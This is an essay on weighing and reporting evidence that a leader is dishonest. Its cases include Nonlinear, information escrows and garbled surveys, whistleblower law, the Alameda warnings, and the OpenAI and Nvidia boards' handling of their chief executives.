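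The founders learned of the planned post less than a week before it appeared. They spoke to Pace for three hours, about 60 hours before publication, and he included a summary of their replies that one of them had approved. But they said many of the claims were false and asked for another week to gather proof. Pace refused, and they threatened to sue for libel. Someone else, who had seen a draft, warned him of errors, and Pace corrected some of them. Two hours before publication, the same person sent messages that cast doubt on another claim, which Pace left in.

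The founders replied that December in *Nonlinear's Evidence*, with an appendix of about 200 pages. They said the drugs were legal medicine from a pharmacy. They cited a work contract and recordings of Chloe's job interviews to rebut the claim that they had refused to put her pay in writing. They valued her whole package, including travel and housing, at about $70,000 a year. They also said Alice had lived apart from them for two of her four months, although Pace had reported that the employees could not. They accepted that both employees had felt bad, but denied mistreating them.

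The two sides also disagreed about a message one founder sent Alice after she left. Pace thought it was a veiled threat to destroy her career for speaking out. The founders paraphrased it as saying that if Alice did not stop attacking them, the founder would have to tell the truth about her, which would end her career. They called this a fair warning to someone spreading falsehoods. Even on their account, a former employee could reasonably have found such a message frightening, whether or not her complaints were accurate.

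Pace and a colleague gave several reasons for not waiting. The sources feared retaliation and had been expecting a fixed publication date, and publicity might protect them. A delay would take more working time, and if every critic had to satisfy the organisation being criticised, few would publish anything. The colleague thought the libel threat was intimidation. Rumours were already hurting Nonlinear, and publishing specific claims would at least let it respond. Pace added that much of his evidence did not depend on the points the founders wanted to disprove.

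Critics replied that readers rarely revise a first impression fully, so a rebuttal three months later could not undo the damage. They also pointed out that refusing to wait did not prevent retaliation. One critic put an anonymised version of the dilemma, drafted with the colleague's help, to three journalists. The first would have delayed publication. The second said she would not let a deadline force her to publish a story she wasn't happy with. The third said it depended on whether the organisation could produce evidence quickly.

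Pace should have given the founders the week they asked for. They already knew who Alice and Chloe were, so refusing did not protect anyone's identity. He had spent months on the investigation, and the founders were offering documents that could settle some disputed facts. A fixed deadline would have stopped them from delaying indefinitely. He could have kept copies of the evidence and published at once if they retaliated. None of this shows that his overall picture was wrong, since proof of what Chloe agreed to in a contract would not establish whether she felt free to leave.

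Keeping complaints private can be unfair too. The founders say that for a year and a half, people shunned them and withdrew invitations to events because of rumours they had no proper chance to answer. In a comment on *Closing notes on Nonlinear investigation*, a manager of the team that handles complaints in the effective altruism movement explained that the team sometimes doesn't act if it lacks permission to ask for the accused person's side. This protects the accused from a one-sided decision and the complainant from exposure, but it can leave a true complaint unresolved for years.

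A company's board can secure the messages, order the founders not to contact the witnesses and limit the founders' powers for a week while it reads their evidence. Pace could do none of these things, which makes his fear of delay easier to understand, but a board could not use that fear as an excuse.

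## What should employees do with what they have seen?

An employee who has seen a leader mislead someone should write an account of it the same day, and then consider telling a person the leader doesn't control. The employee doesn't have to decide whether the leader is dishonest in general, because that usually takes several accounts and most witnesses have only one.

A false statement is not always a lie. A witness can ask whether it was false when the leader made it, whether the leader knew, whether the listener was likely to rely on it, and whether the leader corrected it after learning the truth. The last is often the easiest to observe. Suppose the finance director of the chemical company had emailed the chief executive after the talk with the lenders: "I don't think the customer has signed yet. Shall I tell the bank?" A chief executive who had misspoken would probably have said yes.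 A refusal would have been better evidence of deceit than the original remark. But sending such an email lets the leader know who noticed, so it isn't safe for everyone.

### A poor report and a better one

Suppose the finance director writes this to the chairman:

> The chief executive is a compulsive liar who conned the bank over the new contract. Everyone in finance knows it.

The chairman can't check any of it. "Compulsive liar" is a conclusion, "conned" assumes that the chief executive knew the truth, and "everyone" could mean six eyewitnesses or one person and a rumour. Here is the same episode, reported properly:

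> On Tuesday 4 March 2025, at about 10 a.m., the chief executive, the treasurer and I had a video call with two people from the bank. The chief executive told them, in roughly these words, "The customer has signed." I wrote that in my notebook during the call. I received the signed contract on 11 March, and both signatures are dated that day. I don't know what the chief executive believed on 4 March. The customer had emailed us both the day before that the terms were "agreed", and the chief executive may have taken that to mean signed. I didn't correct the statement on the call, and I don't know whether anyone did later. I haven't discussed this with the treasurer. On 20 March I told the company's lawyer, who then told me about an episode of her own. You should also know that the chief executive cut my bonus in January. The notebook and the email are in my office.

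The second version sounds less damning, but it is much more useful. The chairman can question the treasurer before she has heard anyone else's account, and ask the bank for its notes of the call. He can also test the innocent explanation. If the chief executive had replied to the customer's email by asking when they would sign, "agreed" could not have caused the mistake. The chairman would probably have found out about the bonus anyway, and would have trusted the report less if the finance director had hidden it.

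A witness with a second-hand story should name the person who told it and add nothing to it. For example, a plant manager who knows only what the board's secretary said about an inspection should report only that. Someone who writes an account months later should date it to when it was written, because a reconstructed diary that looks like a daily one can discredit everything else the witness says. It also helps to record occasions when the leader volunteered bad news.

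### Keeping records lawfully

The safest record is the witness's own description of what happened, with a note of where the company keeps the relevant documents but no trade secrets or customers' data. Forwarding those documents to a private email account may break the employment contract and gives the company a separate reason to dismiss the witness. Secret recordings are also risky. California generally requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, while New York requires only one participant's.

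The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official if the sole purpose is to report a suspected breach of the law. An employee who thinks documents are essential should ask their own lawyer before copying anything.

### Why people with one piece each stay silent

Each of the five witnesses at the chemical company could reasonably think that their episode was too small to report, or that somebody had already told the board. The first person to speak also takes the greatest risk. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, describe this "first-mover disadvantage" in cases of sexual harassment. The accused will attack the first accuser's credibility, and the accuser must face this without knowing whether other victims exist or would support them.

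Reporting misconduct can seriously harm the person who reports it. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) cites research in which people who reported violence by a co-worker suffered large falls in employment and earnings that lasted at least five years. The violence itself may have caused part of these losses, so the research does not show how much was due to reporting.

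Contracts can keep people quiet as well. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of shares at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The paper also describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the dismissal may deter her colleagues from speaking up either way.

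### Information escrows and Callisto

An information escrow is meant to remove the disadvantage of being the first to report someone. It holds each allegation until a set number of people have named the same person. People who file an allegation don't know whether theirs is the first or the one that will trigger the release.

Ayres and Unkovic think an escrow should also reduce copycat accusations, because later depositors have not heard about the earlier ones. If two people who have never spoken describe the same unusual behaviour, each account makes the other more credible. But an escrow does not protect against people who agree on a story before depositing it.

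The main risk of an escrow is that it locks away a report somebody would have made openly. Suppose five colleagues have each seen a chief executive lie, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it openly. The board then has a 41% chance of hearing from at least one of them. Now suppose an escrow releases reports only once two people have filed them, and nobody reports openly any more. If the escrow raises each person's chance of reporting to 20%, the chance of a release is only 26%. At 40%, it is 66%. So the escrow improves the board's chance of hearing only if it makes people much more willing to report. Ayres and Unkovic would reduce this risk by letting depositors make an open complaint at any time.

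Callisto, an American non-profit, built the best-known escrow, for students who had experienced sexual assault. A student could write a private, time-stamped record, send it to the university, or have it sent only if another student named the same attacker. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, students entered 30.1% of completed records into the matching system and sent 13.7% to their university. Since 2015, 10% of the records in the matching system had matched another.

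The 90% of reports that went unmatched may still be true, and those attackers may have had other victims. Only about 9% of undergraduates with access had ever visited the site, so a second victim might never have used it. Callisto also reports that survivors who visited the site were six times as likely to report an assault as those who did not. Students who were already thinking of reporting had more reason to visit, so the site probably caused only part of that difference.

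Callisto ended its university partnerships in 2019, according to its *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*, and now serves survivors directly. A legal counsellor reviews each match and then contacts each survivor separately. Callisto's *Our Impact* describes matches involving three or more survivors but gives no current match rate.

A company could not simply copy this for reports about its chief executive. The earlier example assumed that 1% of an honest leader's colleagues would complain of deceit. If 500 colleagues all used the escrow, there would be a 96% chance of at least two complaints, so a threshold of two would flag almost every honest leader of a large company. In a management team of eight, two matching reports would be much stronger evidence of deceit, but the chief executive could easily guess who had made them. A company's escrow should therefore set its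 threshold according to how many people could have complained, and match reports of similar conduct rather than any two reports that name the same person.

### Are two escrowed reports less credible than two open ones?

Lee and Suen argue that escrowed reports are weaker evidence than open ones. The timing of open reports helps to separate victims from liars, but depositing a report in escrow has almost no downside, so both groups do it immediately and the timing no longer distinguishes them. In the earlier numerical example, two escrowed reports would have a likelihood ratio of only 3, compared with 7.24 for two prompt open ones.

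The escrow does bring out more true reports. In the same example, about 65% of pairs of victims would end up reporting openly, compared with 31% of pairs of liars. Under the escrow, every pair of both kinds would report. A board that uses reports only to decide what to investigate should welcome the extra ones, since it can check them against documents. But if a university required a likelihood ratio of 4 to act, two escrowed reports would never be enough. Victims would learn this and stop depositing reports, and the university would then know less than it did before the escrow.

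Secrecy might also encourage false accusations. A rival who wants the chief executive's job can deposit a false story at little risk, knowing that nobody will challenge it unless a second accuser appears. The accused may first learn of the allegation years later, after deleting the emails that would have disproved it. An escrow can reduce this danger by requiring accusers to give their name and a full account, and by warning them about the consequences of lying, though these measures also put off some honest people.

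Keith Hiatt, a human rights specialist whom Pei and Strulovici quote, raised a different objection. He worried that Callisto might entrench the attitude that women need corroboration before anyone will believe them. Similarly, if employees know that a company's board waits for a match, someone with one well-documented report may conclude that the report isn't worth making.

### Reporting under intimidation

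*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies what happens when a wrongdoer can threaten the only witness. Suppose a board inspects the chief executive's expenses if, and only if, the finance director complains. An inspection then reveals the complaint. The chief executive need only threaten the finance director with retaliation if an inspection ever happens, and the complaint may never come. A board whose inspections depend too closely on reports can therefore end up receiving none.

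Their remedy is to make the board's response less informative. Suppose the finance director complains in 5% of quarters, and the board also inspects the expenses at random in 20% of the other quarters. Complaints would then cause only about 21% of inspections. The chief executive can still punish the finance director after every inspection, but would usually be punishing someone who had said nothing. In a slide presentation, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) suggest that an organisation applying the theory should start with mild enforcement and enough noise for witnesses to feel safe, then strengthen enforcement while keeping each report equally ambiguous.

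### Recording some "no" answers as "yes"

The same idea works in surveys. In the older method, respondents roll a die in private and, on certain numbers, say "yes" whatever the truth. This makes a "yes" deniable, but nervous people often ignore the die and say "no". If most of them do that, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a version called hard garbling, in which the survey system itself changes a random 20% of "no" answers to "yes" and leaves every "yes" unchanged.

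Researchers can still work out how many people meant "yes":

true share = (recorded share − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

If the system records 26.2% of answers as "yes", about 7.7% of people actually answered "yes". Only about 29% of the people recorded as "yes" gave that answer, so a manager who saw the data could not tell who had complained.

The researchers telephoned 2,245 workers from two plants of a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They asked each worker about their own supervisor, and randomly assigned workers to answer either directly or with hard garbling.

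| Conduct | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Workers reporting it under hard garbling | Teams with at least one victim | Of those teams, share with a second victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 13.5% | 72% | 17% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.7% | 25% | 14% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7.7% | 40% | 8% |

Protection from identification clearly made people more willing to report, but the size of the effect is uncertain. For sexual harassment, the estimated increase was 4.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 8.6. Neither having the interviewer build rapport with the worker nor leaving out questions about the worker's team had a clear effect. The study could not check whether the reports were true, and the same protection would also make a worker with a grudge feel safer reporting.

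As the last column of the table shows, an escrow rule that required two victims in the same team would have missed 92% of the teams in this factory with a report of sexual harassment. The true figure may be lower, because the calculation used about seven workers per team and may have left out other victims. But some teams may have had only one victim, since a supervisor may harass one person at a time.

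VoxDev suggests responding to a garbled report with training, a more thorough annual review or moving the worker to another team, and investigating further before dismissing anyone. For a chief executive, the method would work only in a large survey. A board could ask staff whether anyone had told them to give directors inaccurate information in the past year. But with 200 answers and a true rate of 5%, chance alone could move the estimate from below zero to about 12%. Fixing the exact number of switched answers would make the estimate more precise but protect staff slightly less if the data leaked.

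### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law. Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in 2024 for a right to warn the public. Sayidali and colleagues point out that whistleblower laws were little help to them because the risks they feared were not illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by protecting staff at developers of the most advanced AI models who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*,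 reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and to brief their directors and officers on those reports every quarter. If a report accuses an officer of wrongdoing, the company must leave that person out of the briefing. A safety report about a chief executive could therefore reach the board without the chief executive seeing it first.

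New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety frameworks and incident reports but does not include whistleblower protection, so staff there have to rely on the state's general labour law.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or "AI violations", which include breaches of federal law and failures to respond properly to a substantial danger. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that 22 groups have backed the bill. In June 2026, LegisLetter's page showed no action since the bill was introduced and referred to a committee on 15 May 2025. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list dated 3 August,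 did not include it among enacted laws.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, former staff, contractors, shareholders and directors, but it is of little use to someone who works only in California.

| Law | Reports it covers | Would it cover a report that a chief executive misled the board, if no law was broken? |
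|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Only if the deception concerned such a danger |
| New York labour law | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Only if the deception concerned such a danger |
| Federal bill, if passed | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a serious danger | Only if the deception concerned a security lapse or such a danger |
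| EU directive | Breaches of listed EU laws, or conduct that defeats their purpose | Rarely |

So SB 53 might well protect a safety engineer in California who reports that the chief executive told the board a dangerous model had passed a test it had failed. It would not protect a finance director who reports that the chief executive invented a customer. But employees don't usually have to be right about the law to be protected. If the company's shares trade on an American stock exchange, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects an employee who reasonably believes that the reported conduct is fraud against shareholders, even if it isn't. It is safer to ask a lawyer which law might apply before sending a report, because protection can depend on who receives it.

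### The warnings about Alameda Research

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 with colleagues from the effective altruism movement. In April 2018 several senior managers, including his co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, asked him to step down. He refused, and they left with about half the staff. Charlotte Alter reported in Time magazine in March 2023 that they had accused him of dishonesty, poor record-keeping and inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

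Alter reports that in 2018 and 2019 Mac Aulay and others warned leaders of the movement, including the philosopher William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who worked for a large charitable foundation. Some of those warned saw the dispute as an ordinary quarrel at a young company. Lenders were more cautious. Michael Lewis writes in *Going Infinite* (2023) that wealthy effective altruists who had lent Alameda money took much of it back.

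Bankman-Fried started the exchange FTX in 2019 and became one of the movement's largest donors. Beckstead later ran FTX's charitable fund, and MacAskill advised it without pay. In March 2022, Elon Musk texted MacAskill to ask whether he would vouch for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" FTX collapsed that November with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later.

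The 2018 warnings did not describe the fraud, though they are easy to read that way now. FTX did not yet exist, and the former employees told Alter that they had not foreseen a crime on that scale and had no single decisive piece of evidence. One of the worst-sounding problems even had a partly innocent explanation. According to Lewis, about $4 million of cryptocurrency went missing before the split and later turned up at a South Korean exchange. Nobody had stolen it, but losing track of that much money showed that the firm had poor controls.

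Knowing the outcome distorts such judgments. In an experiment Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published in 1995, people considered whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About a quarter of those who judged in advance thought it should. When others were told that the flood had happened, more than half found the city negligent for not paying, though the evidence about the risk was the same.

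A fairer test is what the warnings justified at the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of founders of financial firms go on to commit a major fraud, and that a walkout over honesty is five times as likely at their firms as at others. A walkout would then raise the probability of a major fraud from 2% to about 9%. If the real figures were anything like these, most founders whose staff had walked out would never commit a major fraud, and it would have been wrong to denounce Bankman-Fried publicly as a fraudster on that evidence.

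But 9% is more than enough to justify asking who controlled the money and whether anyone independent had checked the accounts. It is also a good reason not to vouch for someone's character. Recipients could cite the nearly $2 billion that professional investors had put into FTX by 2022 as an independent check, but it was a weak one because each investor could be reassured by the others' investments.

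The recipients could also have written the warnings down, noting the date, who had said what, and which claims somebody had checked. Someone deciding in 2022 whether to run Bankman-Fried's fund or recommend him to Musk could then have gone back to the people who left in 2018 and asked what they had seen.

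## How did the boards of OpenAI and Nvidia handle reports about their chief executives?

Both boards parted with a chief executive and took him back in less than two weeks. Neither has ever published evidence on whether he misled them. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 without hearing his side. Nvidia's directors apparently heard Jensen Huang's side for weeks before he resigned in November 2026, but they reinstated him before their investigation finished.

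### What colleagues reported about Altman

In September 2022 Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, wrote a memo to Sam Altman, its chief executive, headed "Feedback from Mira to Sam". It became public at a trial in 2026, and a Reuters report in The Standard quotes parts of it. Murati told Altman that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and that the company talked about focus but tried to do everything at once. According to the heading, only Altman had access to the memo, so she had taken her criticism directly to him. The quoted passages criticize bad management and don't accuse him of lying.

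Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director of OpenAI, collected examples of Altman's failings for more than a year. In 2023 he put them into a 52-page memo for other directors. *OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Sutskever's deposition (sworn pretrial testimony), in which he confirmed that he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but most of the board had been friendly with Altman. He acted after several directors had left.

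The quoted questioning covers two of the memo's examples. The first, that Altman had set Murati against another executive, Daniela Amodei, was second-hand, since Sutskever said he had heard it from Murati. In the second, according to the memo, Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have its president, Greg Brockman, fired. Sutskever complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions, which describes indecision more than deceit.

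Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes stronger evidence. Hagey reports that screenshots of Murati's workplace messages supported much of the memo. In one of them, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said a new model did not need to go before a joint safety board. When she asked the company's top lawyer, he did not confirm this. That could have been a misunderstanding, but the message was written at the time, and the directors could have checked Altman's claim with one phone call to the lawyer.

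Much of the memo came from one colleague, Murati. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had fully believed what she told him, and that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

### The dismissal and the staff letter

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Sutskever and the three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Brockman, the only other director besides Altman, did not know about the plan and resigned in protest. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

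The vast majority of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and many threatened to leave. Sutskever signed it too. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). That reason has no bearing on whether his memo was accurate. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

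The letter is weak evidence about Altman's candour. Most signatories had never seen him brief the board, and they had jobs and shares to protect. They would have had much the same reasons to sign whether or not he was honest with directors. But the letter was very good evidence of how much his dismissal would harm OpenAI, which the directors had badly underestimated.

### What the WilmerHale review found

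After Altman's return, OpenAI had the law firm WilmerHale investigate the dismissal. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the company published only a summary of the findings, described in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024). The lawyers found that the directors had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but had not let him address their concerns or realised that dismissing him would destabilise the company. They also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to The Japan Times, they attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust".

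The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is narrow, because a leader's conduct can make dismissal reasonable without making it compulsory. The summary also lists concerns that did not lead to the dismissal, including product safety, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and business partners. That list does not include Altman's statements to the board, which were what the directors had complained about.

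OpenAI did not say publicly which of Sutskever's examples the lawyers checked, or what they concluded about each. So neither Altman's supporters nor his critics can fairly cite the summary as proof of whether he was candid.

### Witnesses at the Musk trial

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company and its leaders for abandoning its non-profit mission. He wanted the court to remove Altman. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, and several people involved in the dismissal testified under oath.

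Toner said that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, and that it concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley also testified, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors criticised Altman's honesty and integrity. When a lawyer asked Murati whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said, "Not always." She added that he had undermined her and set other executives against one another. Sutskever confirmed what he had written in his memo.

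Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all of their direct dealings. This is first-hand evidence, but a leader can be honest with one colleague and mislead another. Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chairman when Altman returned, said that Altman had been open about his outside investments and had sent a note listing his conflicts of interest before the board updated its policy on them. Volunteering that list is a relevant example of candour, but Taylor saw how Altman treated the board only after an earlier board had dismissed him for lacking candour, when almost anyone would have been careful.

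Altman rejected the accusations and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." OpenAI's lead lawyer called Musk's approach "character assassination".

The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. The court never had to decide whether Altman was honest, so its ruling is no evidence either way.

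### Eight witnesses, but how many independent reports?

While questioning Altman, Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to people. Their accounts were not all independent, because Sutskever had relied on Murati, and Toner and McCauley had sat through the same board meetings and heard Sutskever's concerns. Musk was suing OpenAI and owned a competitor. His lawyer had also sought out such witnesses, with a court's help.

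With the figures used earlier for the chemical company, eight independent reports would raise the probability of habitual deceit to 99.7%, compared with 59% for three.

On the other hand, these complaints came from a small group, the chief technology officer and directors, who had seen far more of Altman's conduct than most employees had. Three or four complaints from ordinary employees would have meant little at OpenAI, which had about 770 employees in 2023. Four of the five other directors voted to dismiss him.

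The directors also had evidence of their own. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She was not under oath, but her claims about his candour were first-hand and did not depend on Murati. The directors could have checked them against the board's minutes.

Murati and Sutskever have since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI, which gives them a motive to criticise Altman now. That motive does less to explain the memos, which they wrote while they still worked at OpenAI.

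Taken together, the evidence more than justified an urgent investigation, but it did not justify dismissing Altman without a hearing, because nobody had yet checked the examples or asked him to explain them.

### Could the directors have done something else first?

Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not show Altman the memo because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The following week showed that he had reason to worry about Altman's influence. But the directors already had copies of the messages, so Altman couldn't have destroyed that evidence. The directors could have briefly put him on leave, given him the most serious examples and heard his answers within days. They could also have hired a firm like WilmerHale before dismissing him instead of leaving that to their successors.

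If OpenAI's directors thought putting Altman on leave was too risky, they could have started with milder measures, such as asking him to confirm important statements in writing and arranging for Murati to brief them directly. These would have been easier to defend to the staff.

The directors hurt themselves most by not explaining their reasons. Hagey reports that they felt unable to reveal that Murati had contributed to the evidence. That was a good reason to withhold her screenshots, but they could still have described their own experiences with the ChatGPT launch and the start-up fund without exposing anyone. thezvi, who thinks Altman has a severe problem with lying but would not want a generic executive to replace him, argues that the dismissal would have succeeded if its supporters had explained their reasons from the start.

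The best defence of the directors is that they were responsible for a non-profit's mission and could not supervise someone whose statements they had to keep checking. One new director friendly to Altman could also have ended their majority. WilmerHale accepted that the decision to fire him was theirs to make. But their haste defeated their purpose, because it left Altman in charge with three fewer directors willing to challenge him. If they were wrong about him, they also publicly accused an honest man of not being candid.

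The people who reinstated Altman also had a strong case. OpenAI might have lost most of its staff within days, and nobody had yet substantiated the accusations. They commissioned an outside review, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Those were sensible measures short of removal. But they reinstated Altman before the review had begun, and when it ended they asked the public to accept that he was the right leader without publishing a finding on the original charge. They could have published whether the lawyers had substantiated each main allegation without naming the witnesses.

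### Nvidia loses and reinstates Jensen Huang

Nvidia makes the most widely used AI chips. In early November 2026 the press reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation). She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that the US government was investigating for smuggling chips to China. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Jensen Huang told senators that he does not believe she was a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

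On 8 November Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation. In the same statement it expressed confidence in Huang and said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised the company's secrets. Two days later the independent directors hired a former federal prosecutor and his law firm to conduct it. Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia gave no reason, but CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reports that the board had been preparing to oust him. According to Bloomberg's *Whatever. I don’t care* (2026), Huang had spent weeks denying allegations about his conduct and fighting to keep his job, and the company had no succession plan.

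Nvidia's board gave a reason five days later. Kahl (2026), in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*, quotes the board's new chairman, Harvey Jones, telling investors that Huang had resigned after disclosing behaviour "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". Jones added that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, but on 22 November the same board voted unanimously to do so.

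The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026) repeats a Wired report in which several unnamed sources said the board's main concern was that Huang had repeatedly been dishonest. That is weak evidence, because readers can't tell who the sources were or whether they had spoken to each other. But when Nvidia reinstated Huang, it said that the directors had held a series of meetings with him and were now "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor", which suggests that his candour had been in doubt.

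If Huang denied something to the directors and later admitted it, they had unusually good evidence because they heard both statements themselves. Nvidia has not said whether this happened.

### What changed in five days?

Between Jones's statement and the vote, Nvidia's shares fell sharply, and Musk and many technology founders campaigned for Huang's return. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump took credit for persuading the board, and that the shares were up about 34% by midday after the announcement. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) adds that Trump telephoned Huang twice while he was out of the job. Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board.

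Neither the share price nor the government's assurances are evidence about whether Huang had misled the directors. The share price measured how valuable investors thought he was, and the assurances concerned national security and came from an administration whose president wanted him back. The only relevant new evidence the board mentioned was its meetings with Huang, which would not have added much without documents to check his answers against. His promise to be open in future doesn't show that he had been honest, because a leader who had deceived the board would have made it too.

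The best defence of Nvidia's board is that it had learned how much Huang's departure would cost shareholders. A huge loss is a legitimate reason to demand stronger evidence before removing someone, but the board should then have said so. It did keep the investigation going and take some sensible precautions. Nvidia has a new board committee to oversee national security and export controls, and is recruiting a chief compliance officer who will report to a committee of directors rather than to Huang.

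Jones declared "every confidence" in Huang before the investigation had finished, and the committee in charge of it consists of directors from the board that reinstated him, who would be embarrassed by a report that he had lied to them. The investigation could also end without settling whether he was candid with the board, because Nvidia set it up in response to reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him.

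In Tian (2026), *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a Yale professor who has studied boards for five decades, calls this board the weakest he has seen. Kahl puts more of the blame on the period before the crisis, when the directors let the company become so identified with its founder that they seemed to have no credible alternative to offer investors.

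| | OpenAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Public reason for the departure | Lack of candour, without examples | None at first, then a breach of company standards |
| Chance to answer beforehand | No | Apparently, over several weeks |
| Outside investigation | Began after the leader's return | Began before he resigned, unfinished when he returned |
| The directors afterwards | Three of the four who dismissed him left | The board stayed |
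| Published finding on candour | None | A statement that the board was satisfied, without evidence |

### When a removal may not last

Neither board could make the departure last, and the earlier formula for removal did not allow for that. Let q be the probability that a removal lasts. Wrongly removing an honest leader still costs R, but removing a dishonest one prevents the harm K only if the leader stays out. Leaving aside the risk of a bad successor, removal is better than doing nothing when

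p > R ÷ (R + q × K)

If K is nine times R and the removal has only a one in five chance of lasting, the threshold rises from 10% to 36%.

A leader who seems irreplaceable can therefore keep the job despite much stronger evidence of misconduct than one with an obvious successor. This gives a dishonest leader a reason to avoid training a successor and to keep investors and staff personally loyal. A board can guard against this by preparing a successor before any reports arrive and by writing down reasons it can publish on the day of a dismissal.

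### The Senate hearing in December

On 3 December 2026 Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee for about three hours, two days after members of the House questioned him privately for more than eleven. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he publicly acknowledged for the first time that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He and the company had long denied it. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of repeatedly lying about chip sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

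Whether the denials were lies depends on what Huang knew when he made them. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taiwan that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. He told the senators that he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. Some time after he learned this, Nvidia discovered that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and in June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

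Huang may have meant that a suspicion is not evidence. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he says Nvidia has still found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is also investigating. But if he already knew that a customer under investigation was resisting inspection, his answer reassured listeners far more than he had grounds to. Emails showing when he learned of the resistance could settle this, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records.

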